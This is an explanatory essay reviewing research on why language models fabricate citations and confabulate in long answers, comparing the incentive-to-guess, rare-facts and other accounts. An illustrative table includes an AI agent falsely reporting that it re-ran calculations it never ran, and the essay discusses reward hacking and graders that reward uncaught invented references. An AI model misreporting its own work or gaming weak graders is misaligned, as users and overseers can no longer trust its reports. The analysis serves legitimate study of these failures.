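# Do Incentives to Guess Explain Fabricated Citations and Long-Form Confabulation?

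## The question, and the kinds of error it covers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Some are as small as a wrong birthday, but others are court cases that never happened, which lawyers and people representing themselves keep citing in filings. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one database listed 1,058 court decisions on the problem from the United States alone at the start of June 2026.

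One explanation, from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is that models guess because the tests developers use to tune and select them reward a guess over "I don't know". In its standard example, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The question has one right answer, a grader can check it in a second, and "I don't know" is an easy reply.

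When a lawyer types "Write a brief with supporting cases," there is no answer key. The brief will contain dozens of statements, and the lawyer asked about none of them in particular. "I don't know" would be an odd reply to the whole request, but a careful writer leaves out a doubtful case. This is omission, leaving a doubtful detail out of an answer the model otherwise gives, as distinct from abstention, which is declining to answer.

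So an explanation designed for the birthday question may not carry over to the brief, a list of scholarly references, a biography, or a software agent's account of its own work. Kalai and colleagues write that they chose single factual questions for simplicity. They include requests such as writing a biography by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error. This treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout, and they grant that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for such requests.

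### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or a piece of one (the word "DEEPSEEK", for instance, can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K). Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

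p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", ordinary English calls for a date, and the model assigns some probability to each possible date. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words. They don't blame the whole problem on autocomplete, because human speakers also produce one word at a time.

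The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token well across a very large corpus of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the argument, explains that the corpus contains fluent writing but no labels marking which sentences are true. Models learn spelling and bracket matching almost perfectly because both follow regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn.

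Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it to do so, using examples of good answers, human ratings of its answers, or rewards for getting a task right. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

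A model's parametric memory is whatever it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. It includes no list of titles that the model could check a reference against, and the model produces real and invented titles by the same procedure.

Search changes the inputs to that procedure. A model with a search tool can send out a query, and software places the results in the text the model is continuing, so the next tokens depend on a real web page as well as on the weights. But the model still writes the reference itself. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that when three search-enabled models were asked for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers, only about half the entries were correct in every field. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports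 that models given real search results still fabricated 3–13% of their URLs.

### Six kinds of error

Suppose that a hydrologist named Hanna Verrick published exactly one article, "Gravel Movement in Braided Rivers", in 2014. Both she and the article are invented, as are all the examples in the table. Each example shows one way a model could be wrong about her.

| Kind of error | Invented example |
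|---|---|
| A work that does not exist | The model cites Verrick's 2017 article "Flood Memory in Gravel Beds". She never wrote it. |
| A real work with wrong details | The model cites the 2014 article, but dates it 2016 and adds a co-author. |
| A real work cited for something it does not say | The model cites the 2014 article as evidence that dams halve the supply of gravel. The article does not discuss dams. |
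| An invented quotation | The model puts a sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to page 9. The sentence appears nowhere in the article. |
| A false detail in a longer text | A two-page biography of Verrick dates her doctorate to 2009. She finished in 2011, and the user had not asked. |
| A report of a step not taken | The user tells an agent to check the article's calculations. It replies that it re-ran them and got the same numbers. It ran nothing. |

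Here, "fabricated citation" means only the error in the top row, a reference to a work or court case that does not exist. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, uses a broader definition. It treats a citation as a set of five fields (title, authors, link or identifier, venue, year) and counts it as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all the essential ones. A real article listed with the wrong authors would then be in the same category as an article that does not exist. This definition is reasonable for catching bad references but less helpful for explaining them, because a reference with the right title and the wrong year shows that the model had some information about a real work, while a wholly invented one may not.

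Erroneous references are not always easy to classify. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One names a real paper but drops two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it, and lists the wrong conference. Others include a working link to a different paper. Ansari classified 66 of the 100 as total fabrication, meaning no overlap with any real work. By contrast, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) scored unverified references by how closely they matched entries in a publication database and found outright fabrication in only 6% of them. Most of the rest were "probable real" papers that narrowly missed a match, or corrupted versions of real titles.

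I would not read much about models into the distance between 66% and 6%.

The studies' methods differ too much to compare their results directly. Scoring references by their similarity to real titles tends to undercount fabrications, because a long enough list of real titles will contain something that resembles almost any well-formed invention. Ansari coded alone, using data from GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, and the citations in that data had already been missed by human authors and reviewers. Whether the categories overlap also depends on the coder. Ansari found more than one kind of failure in every citation, but *HALLMARK* (2026), another benchmark for citation checkers that drew partly on the same GPTZero data, could assign just one type to each of 57 citations out of 72.

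The table sorts errors by what is wrong with the output, not by how the model came to write it. One of Ansari's "total fabrications", a computer-vision paper that does not exist, had already appeared word for word in the reference list of an earlier preprint, so the model may have copied it from there rather than made it up.

Legal filings can mix these kinds of error. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the source of the count of American decisions above, separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which counsel had used ChatGPT for research, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The database also has a category for outdated advice, such as reliance on a decision that a higher court has overturned. That error is outside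 the table because the case is real and the filing may describe it correctly.

False details in a longer text, or long-form confabulation, are harder to spot than fabricated citations because they come without a reference for the reader to look up. They can also appear in short answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title. All three also gave a wrong year, and one wrongly placed the degree at Harvard, although the question was only about the title.

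The bottom row of the table concerns AI agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The record of its steps, tool calls and reports is called an agent trace. A false report of a step differs from a wrong birthday because the relevant fact is available in the trace, which shows whether the calculation ran. Researchers call hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" if they contradict the training data or the outside world. Reporting a calculation that never ran is closer to the intrinsic kind, as is misreporting an article whose text the search tool has just supplied.

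### What an explanation has to account for

Any explanation of these errors has to account for why models produce falsehoods at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining would produce errors even from a corpus with no mistakes. If they are right, bad training data is an obvious possible cause but cannot be the only one.

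An account of where falsehoods come from does not explain why so many survive post-training, which is meant partly to remove them. Post-training does reduce some kinds, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Hallucinations also tend to be specific and to look right. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for and got a statistical term, a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All were wrong, though two of the three fitted the letters. An unsure model could write "sometime in autumn" instead of a date, or describe the general line of authority without naming a case. An explanation should account for why the output is so often an exact date, or a case with a name, a court and a year.

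In long documents, the hardest thing to explain is why the model doesn't leave out doubtful items. Withholding a doubtful birthday means giving no answer, but dropping a doubtful case from a brief with ten still leaves nine, and the lawyer may never notice. An explanation based on the penalty for saying "I don't know" is therefore incomplete, because the model could drop the tenth case without saying so.

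There are four proposed explanations. On the incentive account, models guess because guessing is rewarded. In the narrow version, the reward comes from benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, and in the broad version it comes from any training or selection signal that favours confident, complete answers, including human ratings. On the rare-facts account, fabrication originates in pretraining, because the model has no pattern from which to predict facts that appear once or never in the corpus. On the recall account, the model fails to retrieve information that its weights hold, or fails to recognise that they don't hold it. The fourth explanation is that once the text contains a falsehood or the start of a format, further falsehoods are the likely continuation.

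Other divisions are possible. For example, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) has a separate heading for mathematical proofs that no computable model can be right on every input. The four are also compatible. Kalai and colleagues use rare facts to explain where many hallucinations come from, and incentives to explain why they persist.

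## The incentive account and how it extends to long answers

Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable, because an unsure model can always say that it doesn't know. This holds even though some questions will stay unanswerable however good models become. Why, then, do assistants still so often give a date instead, even after post-training?

Their answer is about how tests are scored. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026.

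### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday and picks a day at random, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. Guessing therefore scores about 0.003 points on average, which is more than the 0 points for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues state the general version as Observation 1. They represent the test-taker's uncertainty about which answers will be accepted as a probability distribution over possible binary graders. Whatever that distribution is, abstaining never has the highest expected score. Every possible grader accepts at least one answer that is not an abstention. Because there are finitely many plausible answers, at least one of these must have a nonzero chance of earning the point. Its expected score is therefore above zero,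 while the score for abstaining is zero.

This proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, and it applies to any model, including one with a search tool whose search has turned up nothing useful. But Observation 1 only describes the best strategy for a test, and doesn't show that any real model follows it. To argue that real models do, Kalai and colleagues rely on how developers choose between models. They imagine a Model A that says when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is similar except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B earns every point that A earns, plus one for each correct guess, so it ranks higher on any leaderboard with binary grading. A company that tunes its models to climb leaderboards will tend to end up with a model like B.

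This is also why they doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much. They contrast hallucination with some chatbots' overuse of the opener "Certainly". A single test that penalises the word can deal with that habit because starting an answer differently has almost no effect on other tests' scores, whereas abstaining lowers the score on most of them.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question itself. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

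p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2. This must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A threshold of 0 carries no penalty and is simply binary grading.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exams use or have used them, and the American SAT once did. The newer part of the proposal is to tell a language model the penalty in the test question, a kind of question Kalai now calls an open rubric. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, reports that all the models in one experiment abstained more often when told that abstaining would earn partial credit.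 The notes also mention that Anthropic used a net score in a 2026 evaluation, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Guessing still raises the expected net score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The net score also penalizes all errors equally, although a mistake about how much weight an elevator can carry is much worse than a mistake about what PGGB stands for.

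### What the benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know", but the one exception matters here. Co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk on this work that current evaluations penalise errors and "I don't know" equally "in all of them", which is nearly right.

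The nine benchmarks are a poor guide to legal briefs and biographies because they consist of multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, reasoning puzzles, software patches and instructions such as "do not use any commas". The tenth, WildBench, uses requests from real users' chats and has language models grade the replies on a scale from 1 to 10. It comes closest of the ten to testing the kind of writing in which long-form confabulation occurs.

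WildBench's rubric assigns 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as "factual errors, hallucinations, missing key information". Kalai and colleagues infer from the rubric that "I don't know" may score lower than a reply containing hallucinations. They don't report testing this by giving the graders an abstention.

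For long answers, I find the wording of the 5–6 band more informative than the score for abstaining, because it lists hallucinations and missing information side by side. A brief with an invented case could get the same mark as one that lacks a case the reader needed. If graders apply the rubric that way, a model that is unsure about a case scores no worse by including it than by leaving it out, and scores better if the case is real.

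Another weakness of many of these benchmarks, including WildBench, is that they use language models to grade answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders make mistakes even in mathematics, and that they sometimes accept a wrong answer when it is long.

### Twenty claims in one answer

Suppose a grader scored a biography by the rule Kalai and colleagues use to count errors in open-ended answers, giving it 1 point if every statement in it was true and 0 otherwise.

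If a biography has 20 claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model gets the point only when every claim is true, cutting the biography to ten claims raises its chance to 60%, and cutting it to five raises it to 77%. Each added claim lowers the chance of success, so the model's best strategy is to state only the claim it is surest of.

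The same goes for a doubtful tenth case in a legal brief. If nine cases are each 99% likely to be real and the tenth is 50% likely, the brief has a 46% chance of containing no invented cases. Without the tenth case, the chance is 91%. So binary grading by a grader who checks everything would discourage long-form confabulation, but it would also produce useless biographies.

Kalai and colleagues don't propose grading biographies this way, so it would be unfair to treat this as a refutation, but it does mean that their argument about single questions can't simply be applied to long answers. Observation 1 compares abstentions with all other responses. A brief that leaves out the tenth case isn't an abstention, because it can still earn full marks. Whether it scores higher than the ten-case brief depends entirely on the grader. Kalai and colleagues complain that binary evaluations give no credit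 to answers that "omit dubious details", and they want their account to explain why models don't omit more, but their proof covers only "I don't know".

A more forgiving rule would score an answer by the share of its claims that are true, which researchers call factual precision. Under this rule, a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. If 19 of 20 claims are right, the next one must be more than 95% likely to be true to raise the expected score. The rule therefore again encourages the model to write less.

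There is evidence that models respond this way. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give long factual answers, using software that splits each answer into claims and searches the web for evidence. When they rewarded only factuality, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer that states one fact correctly has the same precision as one that states 50 correctly, and it is far easier to produce.

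Counting correct facts as well created a different problem. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to give a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

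T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number the software finds supported. The first part of the reward is roughly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third depends on whether a language model rates the answer above one from the model before training. λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. The reward for detail had to be added deliberately to make a carefully checked model write at length.

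Incentives can explain why the tenth case stays in the brief only if the grader gives credit for additional items and misses many of the false ones.

### When it pays to include a doubtful claim

A little algebra shows how poor the checking has to be. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Kalai and colleagues.

Suppose that a model can include a claim or leave it out, and that leaving it out scores 0. The grader gives a points for each claim it accepts and takes away b points for each claim it catches as false. It accepts all true claims, but it catches a false one only with probability d. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected score for including it is

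p × a + (1 − p) × [(1 − d) × a − d × b]

Including the claim pays when this is above zero, which is the case when

p > [db − (1 − d)a] / [d(a + b)]

The condition is equivalent to (1 − p) × d < a/(a + b), where the left side is the probability that the claim is false and the grader catches it. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, the right side is one-quarter, so the model should include any claim with less than a 25% chance of being false and caught.

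The table gives the lowest p at which including a claim pays, with a reward of 1 point for each accepted claim.

| Chance of catching a false claim (d) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 25% | Below 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | Below 0 | Below 0 | 0 |

With perfect checking, the thresholds match those in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, and they fall as checking gets worse. With a penalty of 3 and a grader who catches half of all falsehoods, including a claim raises the expected score if the claim is more likely than not to be true. If the grader catches only a quarter, including any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score. An entry of "below 0" in the table means that even a claim that is certainly false has a positive expected score.

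References are a good candidate for the bottom rows. A rater has to search for an article to find out that it was invented, and nothing in a well-formed reference shows that a search is necessary. If the rater looks up one reference in ten, and each reference makes the answer seem better researched, then inventing references raises the expected score at any penalty below 9 points.

The calculation treats d as a constant, but it is probably lower for obscure subjects, because graders know less about them too. Suppose a model is 30% sure of a claim and the penalty is 3. If the claim is about Einstein, the grader might catch a falsehood 80% of the time. The chance of being wrong and caught is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, which is above the 25% limit, so the model should leave the claim out. If the claim is about Hanna Verrick, the invented hydrologist from the table of errors, the grader might catch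 a falsehood 10% of the time. The chance is then 7%, so the model should include the claim. The incentive account and the rare-facts account therefore both predict fabrication about obscure people and works, which makes it hard to tell them apart by looking at where errors occur.

The calculation leaves out some effects that could matter. One invented case might ruin the reader's opinion of the whole brief, which would make the true penalty much larger than b. But a rater might also mark an answer down for missing something. Leaving a claim out would then score below 0, and the threshold for including it would drop further.

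### The narrow and the broad version

The narrow version of the incentive account concerns benchmarks alone, and Observation 1 and the benchmark survey support it. The broad version also covers human ratings and reward models, so it needs different evidence. Kalai and colleagues lean towards the broad version in their abstract, where they blame "the training and evaluation procedures", but their formal argument about post-training concerns graded tests.

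Other writers have conflated benchmark grading with training rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram of the causes of hallucination that presents binary grading on tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA as a cause of "reward hacking" in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. But the reward in that kind of training comes from a model of human preferences, not from scores on a multiple-choice test like MMLU-Pro. Benchmarks might have an indirect effect, for example if developers try several training runs and keep the one with the best scores, but that is a separate claim that would need evidence.

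If only benchmarks reward guessing, the narrow version of the incentive account can explain an invented case in a legal brief only if models carry the habit over from test questions. This could happen. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that don't write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On six sets of requests for long factual answers, the reasoning models' hallucination rates were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, where software can mark each answer right or wrong, so a habit of guessing may have spread from those tasks to long answers.

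Chen and colleagues hypothesize, more modestly, that this training concentrated on reasoning and neglected factuality. A model can become less factual because nobody trained it to stay factual, without having learned to bluff. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the models it involves are old by current standards.

Raters and reward models score long answers directly, so the broad version depends on which answers they score highly rather than on habits spreading in this way.

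### What raters and reward models prefer

The best data on this come from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They ran a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected over 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025, then estimated how differences between two answers related to which one won.

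Longer answers tended to win (coefficient 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209). For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

Voters thus appear to have liked citations about equally whether or not the source was relevant to the claim, as one would expect if they rarely clicked on them. In the calculation above, d looks very low for this kind of error.

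These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and a longer answer may win because it is better. The votes are also noisy. In a check of 100 examples, experts agreed with the users 68% of the time once ties were excluded, compared with 50% expected by chance. More importantly for fabricated citations, the models had retrieved the irrelevant pages, so the result is about real sources cited for claims they don't support. It is only indirect evidence about works that don't exist, although a reader who doesn't open a link is unlikely to discover either problem.

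The same data help the broad version explain long answers. For simple factual questions, which made up about 19% of what people asked, the coefficient for length was only 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Most other requests were for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations, where an extra paragraph can seem to add value. So the preference for length was weakest for questions like the one about Kalai's birthday, and stronger for the kinds of answer that the narrow version has trouble explaining.

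Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect. They showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but their trust fell when they checked them. Trust isn't the same as a rating used to train a model, but if raters respond the same way, training would reward invented references whenever raters don't check them.

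I have less evidence on confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) states that annotators often prefer fluent or confident answers even when they are wrong, but it takes this claim from earlier work as a starting point. Its proposed training method labels each answer as factual or not and uses the labels to correct comparisons in which the false answer was preferred.

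Reward models learn from comparisons like these, so they should pick up the same preferences. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) supports this for length. In one test, a model wrote several answers to each request and a reward model chose the best. A reward model designed to resist irrelevant features chose better and shorter answers than an ordinary one, which had apparently been rewarding length that added nothing. In another test, the researchers made the preferred answer in each of 300 pairs much longer without changing its factual content. The extra length had little effect on the modified reward models' ratings. Developers can therefore reduce a reward model's preference for length.

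Reward models can also score answers about obscure subjects too highly. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared predicted rewards with the rewards that answers deserved, in experiments on generating biographies and plot summaries. As the inputs became less familiar, a standard reward model vastly overestimated the reward. A reward model trained to be more conservative did not overestimate in the same way. If a reward model's training data did not include Verrick, it has no basis for detecting that her 2017 article is invented, and this study suggests that it will score the answer too highly.

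Better checking is possible, but it has been slow. Chen and colleagues write that even the best language models can't reliably judge the facts in a long answer, because they hallucinate too. The software they started with, which searches the web for evidence, took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training in which a model continuously writes answers and receives rewards for them. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, so slow checking is now a weaker reason for developers to accept a low d.

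### Can the broad version be wrong?

The broad version risks explaining any behaviour. One could always say that the reward favoured completeness if a model pads its answers with invented detail, or caution if its answers are terse.

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on models that handle images as well as text, in which answers kept getting shorter as the reward for accuracy rose. The answers were often incomplete or simplistic, and the researchers had to add a penalty for wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. This result and the short answers that Chen and colleagues got from rewarding precision show that the broad version is false if it means that every reward favours completeness. The weaker claim that models learn to do whatever their reward favours is more or less a description of reinforcement learning, and it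 doesn't explain anything about citations in particular.

The remaining claim is that fabrication persists where graders give credit for additional items and seldom catch false ones. Researchers can test this if they measure the grader's behaviour before looking at the model's output.

One could first add an invented reference to a good answer that already has a list of references, see whether the reward model's score goes up or down, and then do the same with a real reference. This would be a small change to the rewriting test for length. If the invented reference lowers the score on average, but a model trained with that reward model still invents references, then the reward for inclusion can't be the explanation in that case.

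A harder test would separate the effect of whether a grader can check a claim from the effect of how rare the fact is. Developers could train a model with a grader that can use a library catalogue to check whether an article exists, but can't check whether a quotation appears in a book that isn't online. They could then ask the model about equally obscure works. If the conditional claim is right, invented titles should become much less common, while invented quotations should decline less or not at all. The rare-facts account alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

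Comparing models before and after post-training would also help. The incentive account is about why errors persist, so it is compatible with frequent fabrication in base models. But if the account is right, post-training should remove a larger share of the errors that are easy to catch than of those that are hard to catch. If it removed both at the same rate, the quality of checking would not seem to matter much.

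Outsiders can't easily run these tests on the best-known chatbots because they would need access to the reward models and the raters' instructions. Open models are a more realistic place to start.

Even a successful test would leave one gap, because the calculation depends on p, the probability the model assigns to a claim, and p can be wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a largely sympathetic review of the preprint, objects that a model that has learned to say "I don't know" still can't do so when it is unaware of its own ignorance. If a model is 95% sure that a nonexistent article is real, it will include the article under every threshold in the table, no matter how carefully the grader checks.

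## Rare facts: fabrication as a result of pretraining

A model can assign high confidence to a nonexistent article even if it was never rewarded for presenting guesses as fact. Raters and graders have not scored a base model's output, so if base models invent references, fabrication can begin without an incentive to guess.

Reference lists illustrate why pretraining would lead a model to fabricate citations. In a scholarly article, one entry usually follows another, each with authors, a year, a title and a journal. Scholars don't interrupt the list to say they have forgotten a title. Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a continuation like "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training data contain no such retractions. A model that predicts text well will therefore write another entry whether or not it learned a suitable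 reference in training. If it didn't, the entry will probably be false.

The same reasoning applies to a wrong doctorate date in the middle of a biography. Biographies often give such dates, so a model that imitates biographies gives them too. This account doesn't require anyone to ask about the date or grade it, so it is easier to extend to long texts than an argument about test questions.

### From judging statements to writing them

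Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For every base model,

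error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items the model gets wrong.

Both kinds of mistake on the test lead to errors in writing. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. Suppose instead that the model rejects truths that make up 10% of the training text, giving each a probability below this threshold. If the model is calibrated, 10% of its output also falls below the threshold. True texts can fill only a little of that 10%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half the test.

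The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the two shares differed, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining is a search for such improvements.

The bound allows a model that never errs, but it implies that such a model must be badly calibrated unless it can tell valid texts from errors. For example, a model that only wrote "I don't know", or only repeated documents from its training data, would make no errors but would be very bad at predicting text.

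### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list, and that "I don't know" is also valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data, leaving out abstentions. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

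error rate ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, W is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a billion training examples, the floor before subtracting δ is

0.2000 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 ≈ 0.19

So a well-calibrated base model would get the birthday wrong about a fifth of the time. The lower bound on the error rate is high only when the corpus is large. With a million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the bound drops to 0.08.

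The floor depends on facts the model has seen because they can be used to estimate how common unseen facts are, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 50 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 5%. Likewise, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about 20% of the facts in fresh text from the same source would be new to the model.

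No training method can supply those missing facts. Kalai and colleagues note in their proof that the model's output doesn't depend on the answers to questions its training data never answered, so those answers could be picked at random after training. They also describe a calibrated model that comes very close to the floor. It memorises every answer it has seen, including those it has seen once, and guesses evenly among the possible answers to everything else. In the birthday example, its error rate is at most about 0.20.

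This model abstains only as often as its training text does, which poorly reflects how often the model itself lacks the answer. Someone who writes an obituary knows the person's birthday and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries states birthdays just as confidently, even when it doesn't know them.

At the floor error rate of 0.19 per fact, a biography that stated 20 such facts would have about a 99% chance of containing at least one falsehood, if the errors were independent. Real biographies mix obscure facts with well-known and predictable ones, so their chance should be lower.

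### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

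The 50% figure is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns use the theorem as a guide and don't strictly check the inequality. Bigram models can also make errors unrelated to unseen facts. They use only the previous item to predict the next, so they can join the first half of one true record to the second half of another. Some of the errors may therefore come from a poor model, which Kalai and colleagues list as a separate cause.

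The second experiment is more relevant to chatbots. Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of fictional people, each with seven attributes such as a birth date, a college and an employer. They fine-tuned four small models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on these biographies, varying the singleton rate of the training data from 15.5% to 99.8%. The only training signal was next-token prediction, with no human ratings and no penalty for abstaining. The models still hallucinated, but less when fewer facts were singletons.

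Miao and Kearns measured a model's errors when it completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" and when it wrote biographies freely. In the smallest T5 model, errors on the prompts kept falling as ordinary training went on, while hallucination in free writing remained high. A benchmark of single questions would have shown steady improvement and not revealed the hallucination in longer text.

They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%, with the singleton rate unchanged. This would be expected if calibration forces a model to write about facts it hasn't learned. However, in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.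 The effect of the singleton rate therefore looks more robust than that of calibration.

The published version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", presumably Kalai and Vempala. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by people without a stake in the theorem would be more convincing.

These experiments show that next-token training is enough to produce false biographies, but they don't measure how often a large base model invents references. The best-known example is Galactica, a model that Meta trained on scientific text and released in November 2022. Users found that it made up papers, and Meta withdrew the public demo within days. Meta had not trained Galactica on human ratings, so the episode supports the rare-facts account, but user complaints don't show how often the model invented references. Researchers could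 measure this directly and at little expense by giving an open base model the first half of real reference lists, letting it write the rest, and looking up every entry.

### Are references rare facts?

Kalai and Vempala, who introduced the singleton argument, open their paper with examples of models citing nonexistent article titles. They then argue that their theorem probably doesn't explain these fabrications.

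This is because references are seldom singletons. Researchers want their work to be noticed, so even an uncited paper often appears on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several publication indexes. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent publications, which have not had time to spread across the web. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", and suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. A model may have far more weights than there are articles, but those weights also have to encode everything else the model learns.

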